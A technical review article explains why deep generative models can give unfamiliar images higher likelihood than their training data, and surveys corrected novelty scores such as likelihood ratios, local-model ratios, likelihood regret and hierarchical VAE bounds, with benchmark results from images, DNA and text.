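# Correcting density-based novelty scores: likelihood ratios, typicality tests, input complexity and ensembles

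## Density models as novelty detectors, and how they fail

A novelty detector is a program that tests whether a new input resembles the data a machine-learning system was trained on. One long-standing method uses a generative model, which models the distribution behind the training data. The model assigns a density to every possible input, and the detector treats high-density inputs as familiar and low-density inputs as new. In 2018 researchers found that modern generative models can reverse this order, giving some plainly unfamiliar images higher density than their own training images. Several corrected scores followed. Some compare the density with that of a second model or adjust for how simple the input is, while others test whether the density is typical rather than high, or combine several models. Researchers still disagree about how far to rely on these scores.

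Novelty detectors are needed because most learned systems cannot abstain. A classifier with two outputs, cat and dog, must return one of them even for a photograph of an airplane. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that it may do so with high confidence if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. Similarly, an agent's learned policy outputs some action for every observation. The obvious remedy is to let the system abstain. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of predictors that can withhold an answer, distinguishes abstaining because of ambiguity, where an input falls between known classes, from abstaining because of novelty, where it resembles none of them. For novelty, the survey recommends density models that are separate from the predictor.

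An *in-distribution* input comes from the same source as the training data. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD), or unfamiliar, input comes from any other source. Because the definition depends on an input's source rather than its appearance, a very strange cat photograph from the original collection is still in-distribution, even if it lies where the density is low. A density threshold would therefore make some mistakes even with a perfect model. Neighbouring fields use other names for much the same task. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes novelty detection, which assumes clean training data, from anomaly detection, which allows for a few abnormal training examples.

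In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Christopher Bishop addressed the difficulty of demonstrating that a trained neural network would stay reliable in routine industrial use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important source of error, gave a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty, and tested it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes the decision rule as a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood, which flags an input x if log p(x) falls below a chosen number t. The rationale is that the network was trained on few examples in regions where the training data are sparse, so there is little reason to trust its output there. The rule also needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is a large part of its appeal, since nobody can collect examples of everything that might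 turn up.

The idea stayed current for over two decades. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace it from Bishop to a panel discussion at a machine-learning workshop in December 2017. By then, the density models had changed. Older tools such as histograms and kernel estimates often fail when an input consists of very many numbers, as Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) note in *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists. Deep generative models can handle images with thousands of values, so they seemed to make Bishop's rule usable on such images.

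### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

A density yields a probability only when integrated over a region, since the probability of any exact value of a continuous quantity is zero. Densities can exceed 1. For example, a variable spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.5 has density 2 throughout. Densities also depend on units. Dividing every pixel value in an image by 256 multiplies the density by 256 once for each pixel value, although the image is the same. Densities can therefore be compared meaningfully only on one fixed scale.

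A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, or 3,072 in all. Its density is typically so large or so small that nobody would write it out, and practitioners work with its logarithm, the log-likelihood. Changing the sign, using base 2 and dividing by the number of values D gives the usual unit for reporting results:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

Lower bits per dimension mean higher density.

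The unit comes from data compression. Pixel values are whole numbers, and a continuous density fitted directly to them can rise without limit by forming an ever taller spike at each one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain the standard precaution of adding a random number between 0 and 1 to each value. Each original image then corresponds to a cube of side 1, and integrating the density over that cube gives a probability Q(x). A compression scheme designed around Q needs about −log₂ Q(x) bits to store the image without loss. The average log-density over the cube cannot exceed log Q(x), so the published figure for a model is an upper limit on the storage needed.

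A model that treats all 256 brightness levels as equally likely needs 8 bits per dimension, the same as the uncompressed file. For a 32×32 colour image, that is 24,576 bits, compared with about 10,750 at 3.5 bits per dimension. Small differences per dimension add up over the whole image, so a difference of 0.1 bits per dimension comes to 307 bits, or a factor of 2³⁰⁷ in density.

Theis and colleagues also warned early on that a model can give real images excellent densities while almost everything it generates is noise. If a good image model is mixed with a bad one, such as white noise, so that 99 samples in 100 come from the noise, a real image keeps at least a hundredth of its former density. Its log-likelihood therefore falls by at most log 100, or 6.6 bits. Over 3,072 values that is 0.002 bits per dimension, which is too little to notice. The density at a point is thus a poor guide to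 how much of the model's probability lies in images of that kind.

### Three kinds of model that yield a likelihood

Autoregressive models take the values of an image one at a time. van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known example, PixelCNN. It runs through the image row by row and expresses the probability of the whole as a product:

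p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

In a PixelCNN, each pixel depends on those above it and to its left. Within a pixel, the green value also depends on the red, and the blue on both. A convolutional network outputs 256 probabilities for each value, one per brightness level. Masks block connections from values that come later in the order. An image's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the network gave to its actual values. A value with probability 1/8 adds 3 bits to the negative log-likelihood. Scoring an image takes a single pass through the network, whereas generating one takes a step per value. Nalisnick and colleagues trained the gated variant from *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (2016).

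A normalizing flow instead converts the image, by a chain of reversible steps, into a point z = f(x) with as many values as x. The model assumes that z follows a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and the change-of-variables formula carries the density back to the image:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The second term, the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. In one dimension, let z = 2x. An interval of x of width 0.1 becomes an interval of z of width 0.2, and since both must hold the same probability, the density of x is twice that of z. With thousands of dimensions, the determinant would in general take far too much computation. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) builds its flow from coupling layers, an earlier invention that makes the determinant easy to compute. A coupling layer splits its input in half, copies one half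 unchanged, and also feeds that half to a neural network whose outputs scale and shift the other half. This step is exactly reversible, and its log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Learned convolutions between the layers mix the channels, so that the same values are not copied unchanged every time. Glow reached 3.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, against 3.49 for the earlier flow RealNVP.

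The variational autoencoder, or VAE, assumes that each image arises from a short hidden code z: draw a code from a Gaussian, pass it through a decoder network, add noise. The likelihood is then an average over all possible codes, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, and for a deep decoder this integral is out of reach. A second network, the encoder, proposes a distribution q over the codes that might have produced x, and training maximises a lower bound:

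log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second subtracts the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and so discourages codes that the Gaussian would rarely produce. Duarte and colleagues caution that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood may be large. This is a problem for novelty detection because the gap can differ between inputs, so a low bound may reflect a poor approximation by the encoder rather than a low density. Flows and autoregressive models have no such gap, which is one reason Nalisnick and colleagues did most of their analysis on flows.

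### Rates, AUROC and the test images

The negative log-likelihood under any of these models can serve as a novelty score, with higher values for inputs that look less familiar. The detector flags inputs whose score exceeds a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of familiar inputs it flags, and the *detection rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise these rates but never reduces either.

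Researchers compare novelty scores without fixing a threshold by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate over all thresholds and taking the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three unfamiliar inputs score 3, 5 and 6. The unfamiliar input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 4.5 catches two of the three unfamiliar inputs with no false alarms. Lowering it to 2.5 catches all three but also flags one of the three familiar inputs.

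An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the score ranks inputs backwards. Li and colleagues report a near-chance AUROC of 0.537 for a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, with dogs as the unfamiliar inputs and a score based on distances between the classifier's internal features. Many papers also report FPR@95, which Li and colleagues use to mean the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. This equals one minus the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

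The usual experiment trains a model on one public image collection and tests it on held-out images from that collection and on images from another. The experiments below use five collections as 32 by 32 colour images. CIFAR-10 has photographs of ten classes, including dogs, horses and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has photographs of a hundred classes. SVHN has house numbers from street photographs, CelebA has celebrity faces, and ImageNet is a large, varied photograph collection that researchers shrink to this size. MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing) form a separate pair, with greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values.

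### The 2018 result

Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow small enough for a single GPU. It fit CIFAR-10 test images respectably, coming within about 0.1 bits per dimension of the full-size model. They then scored images from datasets the model had never seen, as well as constant images (every value the same) and random ones. All figures are average bits per dimension.

| Glow trained on | Its own training images | Its own test images | The other collection | Constant image | Random image |
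|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 | 8.686 |

The model gave SVHN house numbers a much higher density than the kind of photographs it was trained on. A house-number image averaged 7,339 bits and a photograph 10,641, where fewer bits mean higher density. The gap of about 3,300 bits is roughly fourteen times the gap between the model's own training and test images. The histograms show the whole set of SVHN scores shifted toward higher likelihood, so the difference in averages is not due to a few unusual images. With this model, Bishop's rule would flag dogs and trucks as novel before house numbers.

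The same reversal appeared with PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs in the table, and it also appeared with RealNVP. A Glow trained on CelebA gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, though the difference was modest for the two CIFAR sets. Other groups noticed similar behaviour at about the same time. Nalisnick and colleagues credit Choi and Jang with independently finding the CIFAR-10 and SVHN reversal in Glow, and two further groups with reporting that a later version of PixelCNN detected outliers unreliably.

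Overtraining does not explain why SVHN scored higher than CIFAR-10. The curves for the two datasets never crossed during training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the result. The volume term seemed a more likely cause, because SVHN scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 on the Gaussian part of the log-likelihood, as it should, but much higher on the volume part. However, when the researchers trained a Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

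Flagging high densities instead of low ones would not solve the problem, because the reversal is not symmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers, and a Glow trained on MNIST does the same to FashionMNIST, so Bishop's rule works in those directions and the flipped rule would fail. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to SVHN's pixel values, which have a similar average to CIFAR-10's but a smaller spread. The flipped rule would also pass random images as the most familiar of all, since they take 15.773 bits per dimension, almost twice as many as an uncompressed file.

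Better models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of various sizes on CelebA and found that the flows with better likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also found that a Diffusion Transformer, a much newer kind of image generator, could fail badly. They scored images by the diffusion loss, the model's error at removing noise, which is a proxy for the likelihood.

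In another of their experiments, they fitted one Gaussian per class to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, then deliberately worsened the fit by moving each Gaussian's covariance toward the identity matrix. Detection improved steadily as the fit got worse, which casts doubt on the hope that a better fit will fix the problem. Because this density model worked on features, the use of raw pixels cannot be the only cause. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) still opens its case with the original example of CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

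### Four diagnoses

Why should images that a model has never seen cost fewer bits than the ones it learned from? An identity from information theory narrows the question. The average cost of images from any source is the entropy of that source, the least that any model could achieve, plus the KL divergence between the source and the model, which measures misfit. For a familiar source P, an unfamiliar source Q and a model p, with H for entropy, the difference in average log-likelihood is therefore

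E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = [H(Q) − H(P)] + [KL(Q ‖ p) − KL(P ‖ p)]

*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* starts from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's decomposition of this difference. Bishop's rule works only if the left side is positive. Training helps by lowering the misfit on P, but it doesn't change either entropy. If Q is simple enough, the first bracket is too negative for the second to offset.

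Nalisnick and colleagues' figures show both effects. A Glow trained on SVHN needs 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, while the CIFAR-10 model needs 2.389. The CIFAR-10 model's misfit on house numbers is therefore at least 0.332 bits per dimension, or about 1,020 bits per image. The likelihood does reflect that the images are unfamiliar, but house numbers need so few bits to begin with that the total stays low even with the extra bits.

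One explanation, from earlier work summarised in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), is that the likelihood mostly measures background statistics and low-level features, such as the way neighbouring pixels tend to match. Photographs and house numbers share these regularities, which account for so many of the bits that the picture's content hardly affects the likelihood. A related explanation is that simple images receive high likelihoods because they are simple. The constant images support this, since they have no content but need the fewest bits of anything in the table. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox* adds newer evidence, as its method of raising the entropy of unfamiliar inputs improved the likelihood ordering across ten pairs of datasets.

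The remaining two diagnoses disagree about whether a perfect density model would solve the problem. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) restates the argument that it would not, because a region of high density can lie outside the *typical set*, the inputs whose log-likelihood is close to the average for samples from the distribution. The typical set holds almost all the probability, so an unfamiliar input near the densest point would then score higher than nearly every genuine sample, even with no error in the model. The other diagnosis, which *Density of States Estimation* attributes to Choi and Jang, is that unfamiliar inputs get high likelihoods through estimation errors, which separately trained models should not all make in the same way. The five averaged Glows and the spoiled Gaussians are both evidence that estimation error is not the full explanation, although averaging likelihoods ignores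 how much the models disagree.

| Diagnosis | Why an unfamiliar input can get high density | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Background statistics | It shares the general regularities that make up most of the likelihood | Likelihood ratio: subtract the log-likelihood of a background model that captures only those regularities |
| Simplicity | Simple inputs cost few bits under almost any image model | Complexity correction: compare the cost in bits with the input's size after lossless compression |
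| Density versus mass | It lies near the densest point, where few genuine samples fall | Typicality test: flag log-likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low |
| Estimation error | The model's density is wrong far from the training data | Ensemble: train several models and penalise inputs on which their log-likelihoods differ |

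## Dividing by a background model

If background regularities account for most of an image's likelihood, one remedy is to measure them with a second model and subtract them. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) arrived at this idea through a problem in genetics. A program that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments can name only the kinds in its training data, but they cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences come from bacteria nobody has identified. When they trained a density model on known bacteria, its log-likelihood barely separated those bacteria from newly discovered ones.

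Their remedy has five steps.

1. Train a density model, the main model, on the familiar data.
2. Make a damaged copy of the same data. Go through each input value by value and, with a fixed probability (the replacement rate), swap the value for one drawn at random. For DNA the draw is from four letters, and for images from 256 brightness levels.
3. Train a background model with the same architecture on the damaged copy. Optionally, penalise large weights during this training, which also keeps the model from fitting fine detail.
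4. Score a new input with both models and subtract the background model's log-likelihood from the main model's.
5. Flag the input as unfamiliar if the difference is below a threshold.

A replacement rate of 10% to 20% worked well in most of their experiments. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing densities, so researchers call the result a likelihood ratio. Scoring takes about twice as long as with one model. Units no longer matter, because rescaling the pixel values multiplies both densities by the same factor.

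### Why the background cancels

Ren and colleagues suppose that every value in an input belongs either to a background part, x_B, which follows general statistics, or to a semantic part, x_S, which carries patterns specific to the training data. In a photograph these might be the backdrop and the object. In a genome they might be the bulk of the sequence and its motifs, which are short recurring patterns. If the two parts are independent, the density factorises:

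p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Writing p₀ for the background model and factorising it in the same way gives

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

The argument now depends on two assumptions. The first is that both models capture the background equally well, which makes the background bracket roughly zero. The second is that the main model is more sharply peaked on the semantic part, because random replacement has destroyed the semantic patterns in the background model's training data. The semantic bracket is then positive for familiar patterns, but near zero or negative for unfamiliar ones, which neither model predicts well.

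The ratio can be computed without deciding which values belong to which part. With an autoregressive model, the two models' log-probabilities are subtracted at each position, so positions where the models make the same prediction add nothing to the score. This form of the argument also doesn't require the two parts to be independent.

Suppose, as an invented example, that in the DNA of some known bacteria half the letters are G, a quarter are C, and A and T make up an eighth each. The background model uses only these frequencies, so it needs 1 bit to encode a G, 2 for a C, and 3 for an A or a T. The main model uses the same frequencies but has also learned the motif TATA, which these bacteria carry. Once a T has appeared, it gives each further letter of the motif a probability of one half, so each of those letters takes 1 bit instead of 3.

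| Invented sequence | Bits under main model | Bits under background model | Log-likelihood ratio, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGCGTATA (familiar) | 1+1+2+1+3+1+1+1 = 11 | 1+1+2+1+3+3+3+3 = 17 | 6 |
| GGCGGCGG (novel) | 1+1+2+1+1+2+1+1 = 10 | 10 | 0 |

The novel sequence contains no motif, but its letters are individually probable, so the main model gives it twice the density of the familiar one. Bishop's rule would therefore flag the familiar sequence as novel, while the ratio ranks the two correctly.

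The example overstates how well the method works, because random replacement also changes the letter frequencies. At a replacement rate of 20%, with new letters drawn evenly from all four, the share of G in the damaged data falls from 0.5 to 0.45, while A and T rise from 0.125 to 0.15. A background model with those frequencies gives ratios of 5.4 and 0.9 bits instead of 6 and 0. The ratios still rank the two sequences correctly, but the novel one now scores above 0 only because it is rich in G. The background never cancels exactly, and the remainder grows with the replacement rate.

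### Black pixels, GC-content and new bacteria

On images, Ren and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN. With FashionMNIST as the familiar data and MNIST as the unfamiliar, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.089. The ratio raised it to 0.973, and to 0.994 with the weight penalty. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930. The standard error of the latter was 0.042 over ten runs, so individual runs must have varied considerably.

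They also traced the raw score's errors to black background pixels. Across the clothing and digit images, the log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of pixels that were exactly zero (black). A handwritten digit is a thin stroke on a black field, so most of its pixels are black and it scores well. The digits with the highest likelihoods were mostly ones, and the highest-scoring clothes were mostly sandals. When the researchers mapped each pixel's contribution, they found that the black background dominated the likelihood, while the object contributed most to the ratio. The digits' ratios clustered around zero, as expected from the cancellation argument, and the clothes' ratios were mostly positive.

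The clothes with the lowest ratios were unusual designs, such as striped dresses, so the ratio can still misclassify a rare example of a familiar category as unfamiliar.

In DNA, the misleading quantity was GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C. Among bacteria it ranges from 16.5% to 75%, and related bacteria tend to have similar values. A new bacterium could therefore get a high likelihood from its GC-content alone, much as the invented sequence did. The ratio was roughly independent of GC-content.

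The benchmark they built for bacteria is closer to real use than a pair of image collections. They downloaded 11,672 genomes and sorted them by genus and by the year the genus was discovered. They used ten genera discovered before 2011 for training, sixty discovered between 2011 and 2016 for tuning, and another sixty discovered later for the final test. The familiar test sequences came from post-2016 genomes of the original ten genera. All sequences were fragments of 250 letters, a common length for sequencing machines. The density model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence letter by letter, and it predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time.

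Here the gain was much smaller. The AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.732 with random replacement alone and to 0.755 with the weight penalty as well, the best result of any method tested. An ensemble of twenty classifiers reached 0.695, and WAIC, a score based on several density models, reached 0.628. But even the best score misordered about one in four pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and at a true-positive rate of 80% its false-positive rate was 47%.

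The results for individual genera are more worrying than the average. Detection improved with genetic distance from the training genera, and the ratio scored close to chance on the two nearest, *Leclercia* (0.514) and *Lelliottia* (0.535). These are the bacteria that a program could most plausibly mistake for a known relative. The ensemble of classifiers did well on both (0.807 and 0.866) but poorly on some others, such as *Dietzia*, where it scored 0.306 and the ratio scored 0.796.

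### Tuning on other unfamiliar data

Ren and colleagues chose the replacement rate and the weight penalty by measuring detection on a separate set of unfamiliar data, whereas Bishop's rule needed no unfamiliar examples. For bacteria, this set contained the genera from 2011 to 2016. For SVHN, it contained greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and for MNIST, it contained images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters in assorted typefaces.

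When no such data are available, they suggest simulating some by randomly altering familiar inputs. In genomics, sequences with 10% of their letters altered led to the same settings as the real new genera did. On FashionMNIST, altering 2% of the pixels led to a replacement rate of 10% and a strong weight penalty, and the resulting score detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.958.

In their tuning table, the same settings gave an AUROC of 0.414 on NotMNIST letters, which is worse than chance. Tuning on the letters instead led to a replacement rate of 30%, which gave 0.798 on letters and 0.996 on digits. So a background model can score very well on one kind of unfamiliar image and fail on another that a person would consider very similar, and tuning on simulated data did not reveal this.

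### What image models have in common

The division into background and object suits images of clothes on a black background better than it suits photographs. In *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020) described the background more broadly, as the local regularities that all natural images share, such as smooth patches. They argued that a convolutional model learns these regularities whatever images it trains on.

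Several of their experiments support this. They trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures, and compared how the models ranked the same images by likelihood. Every pair of models had a rank correlation above 0.96, where 1 means identical order. A model trained only on house numbers therefore ranks images in almost the same order as one trained only on photographs. The Tiny Images model needed 3.41 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test images, against 3.40 for a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. Training specifically on CIFAR-10 thus saved only about 31 bits per image, out of more than 10,000.

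Much cruder models rank images similarly to Glow. One such model is a histogram of the differences between each pixel and the average of its immediate neighbourhood. Summing the log-probabilities of these differences over an image gave a score with a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihoods. For small Glow models that saw only patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlation was above 0.95.

Another experiment separated texture from content. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). An image built from the amplitudes of one picture and the phases of another looks much more like the second picture. But its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with the likelihood of the first picture and below 0.05 with that of the second.

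The architecture also contributes. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers, the model fit FashionMNIST much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9. As in other cases, the model with the worse fit was the better detector. Its raw likelihood detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.81, against 0.15 for the convolutional version.

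In concurrent work on flows, Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson (2020) also found that these models learn local pixel correlations that are not specific to the training collection. This may be because coupling layers predict half of an image's values from the other half, where the neighbouring pixels are usually the best guide. A rule for using neighbouring pixels works on images of house numbers as well as on images of horses. If two models have both learned such rules, subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the rules' effect, and the remainder depends on what the models do not share.

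Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) tested this directly in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. They built an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. Its samples look locally consistent but don't depict anything. They compared this model with a full PixelCNN trained on the same images. The last column of the table below gives the average log-likelihood ratio, computed from their rounded figures.

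| Trained on | Tested on | Full model, bits per dimension | Local model, bits per dimension | Ratio, bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 | 86 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 | −8 |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 2.48 | 2.44 | −31 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 399 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 | 61 |

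The patterns the full model learned beyond the immediate neighbourhood help it predict images like those it was trained on, but help little or not at all with other images. This useful signal is small. It adds about 400 bits to a photograph's log-likelihood, while the raw likelihood favours house numbers by about 3,000 bits.

Dividing by the local model's likelihood gave AUROCs of 1.000 on MNIST, 0.969 on SVHN and 0.949 on CelebA, compared with 0.074, 0.113 and 0.602 for the full PixelCNN's raw likelihood. This version needs no corrupted data or replacement rate, but the user must still choose the neighbourhood size.

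To justify the score, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh write the full model as a product of two "experts", a local and a non-local one:

p_full(x) = p_local(x) · p_nonlocal(x) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The ratio of the full density to the local density is then proportional to the density of the non-local expert, so it can be treated as a likelihood. The formula doesn't show that the non-local expert tracks unfamiliar content, because that expert is defined as whatever remains after the division. The evidence for that is in the table, which leaves out the hardest cases. The researchers excluded pairs such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because their classes overlap.

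With Glow, one can discard local features without a second model by using only the last scale's contribution to the likelihood. Glow processes an image at three successively coarser scales, and the first two dominate the likelihood. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the contributions of the last scale, a 4 by 4 grid, had an average correlation of only 0.26 between models trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihoods. The last scale's contribution alone detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.929.

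### Broad data as the denominator

A background model can also be trained on a larger, more general dataset instead of on damaged data. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained a Glow on a million images from Tiny Images, continued training a copy of it on CIFAR-10, and scored each image by the ratio of the copy's likelihood to the original's. The AUROC rose from 0.088 to 0.939 for SVHN and from 0.693 to 0.892 for LSUN, a large collection of photographs of scenes and objects. For CIFAR-100, whose photographs closely resemble CIFAR-10's, it reached only 0.668, up from 0.517. One general model can serve as the denominator for many specialised ones, whereas a background model that learns from damaged data has to be trained separately for each.

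The researchers improved on these figures by also training the CIFAR-10 model to give the general images a lower likelihood than the general model does, which raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 to 0.845. But this detector has been trained on many unfamiliar images, so it is no longer a density model corrected after training.

Dividing by a broad model assumes that unfamiliar inputs will resemble something in the broad collection. The choice of collection mattered in an experiment on brain scans, which used one type of magnetic resonance image as the familiar data and three other types as the unfamiliar. The raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.533. Dividing by the Tiny Images model, which was trained on everyday pictures, raised this to 0.683, and dividing by a model trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783.

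For text, a suitable broad model usually exists already, because developers commonly take a language model pretrained on vast amounts of text and finetune it on documents from one field. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) divides the likelihood under the pretrained model by the likelihood under the finetuned one, and treats a high result as a sign of novelty. An earlier study had tried this ratio with the small model GPT-2 and found it worse than another method. With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the ratio did better than that method.

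Their test used posts from online newsgroups as the familiar text and sentences from film reviews as the unfamiliar text. With the smaller model, the raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning it was almost always higher for the film review sentences than for the newsgroup posts. This happened because every additional word lowers a text's likelihood, and the posts are much longer than single sentences. The likelihood ratio raised the AUROC to 1.000.

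Subtler differences were harder to detect. On a set of requests to a digital assistant, some of them outside the 150 tasks it could do, the ratio improved the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917, while a method that used the labels of the familiar requests reached 0.982. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still includes the ratio among its detection methods for language models.

On short questions, the ratio could do worse than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). For a model finetuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had AUROCs of 0.214 and 0.130 on two sets of general questions. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues therefore had the finetuned model answer each question and scored the answer too, reasoning that a mathematics model gives odd answers to questions outside mathematics. The ratio for the answer given the question reached 0.739 and 0.751. For a model finetuned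 on law, however, this ratio had AUROCs of only 0.392 and 0.131 on the same two sets, while scoring the answer alone gave 0.908 and 0.888. Scoring the answer alone was above chance throughout, but it reached only 0.638 and 0.614 for the mathematics model.

### Ratios within a single VAE

The damaged-data ratio can fail when it is used with a different kind of density model. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, applied it to variational autoencoders (VAEs). It still worked on FashionMNIST against MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.924, but scored only 0.265 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They suggest that the ratio depends on how well each model predicts individual pixels, which a VAE does not model as closely. A VAE's short code smooths the background and weakens the contrast between the two models.

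Their alternative compares the trained VAE with a version adjusted to the single input under test. The procedure keeps the decoder fixed, starts from the trained encoder, and runs an optimiser that changes the encoder to raise the lower bound on this one input's log-likelihood. The *likelihood regret* is the improvement:

regret(x) = bound with the encoder refitted to x − bound with the trained encoder

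For a familiar input, the trained encoder should already be close to the best available, so the regret is small. A large regret suggests that the input is unfamiliar. The decoder stays fixed, so the model's true density at x does not change, and the regret measures how badly the encoder approximated the codes behind the image. The method thus detects novelty using the gap between a VAE's bound and its true log-likelihood, which is a nuisance when one thresholds the likelihood.

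The regret detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.988 and SVHN with 0.875, and took less than 0.3 seconds per image to compute. LSUN and CelebA were harder, at 0.691 and 0.714, but no other score that Xiao and colleagues tried on their VAE did better on those two.

Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) avoided the refitting in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* by using a VAE with several layers of codes. The lower layers hold details such as edges, and the upper layers hold more of the content. They first confirmed that models trained on different data share low-level features. They showed the same images to one model trained on clothes and another trained on digits, and the two models' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in later ones.

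Their score is the difference between two lower bounds on an input's log-likelihood. The first bound uses codes inferred from the input at every layer. For the second, only the codes above layer k are inferred from the input, and the model generates the lower ones from those. In a model of faces, reconstructions made the second way turned sunglasses into ordinary glasses and, as more layers were filled in, removed them altogether. A large difference between the bounds suggests that the upper layers don't describe the input adequately. As with likelihood regret, the true log-likelihood cancels out.

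This method needs only one model and no damaged data, and Havtorn and colleagues contrast it with methods that build in knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs. It detected MNIST with an AUROC of up to 0.984, and SVHN with 0.891 using their largest model. But the choice of k can reverse the result. For that largest model, the differences calculated from their average figures are about 5.3 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 4.3 for SVHN at k = 1, which wrongly ranks CIFAR-10 as more novel. At k = 2 they are about 16 and 23. For each pair of collections, they reported the k with the highest AUROC, and finding that k requires unfamiliar examples. For practical use, they propose computing the score at every k and flagging an input if any value is far from those of familiar inputs.

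They also point out that scores of this kind would probably fail if the unfamiliar inputs differed only in low-level statistics. This limitation applies to the whole approach, because removing the effect of texture from the score also removes most of its sensitivity to changes in texture.

### When the background model is wrong

A background model that is too similar to the main model removes the signal along with the background. In the limit, the two models are identical and every input gets a log-likelihood ratio of zero. Ren and colleagues' tuning results for bacteria, given as AUROCs on the genera set aside for tuning, show the approach to this limit.

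| Weight penalty | 1% of letters replaced | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 0.664 | 0.719 | 0.763 |
| 0.0001 | 0.768 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.764 |
| 0.001 | 0.762 | 0.755 | 0.748 | 0.706 |

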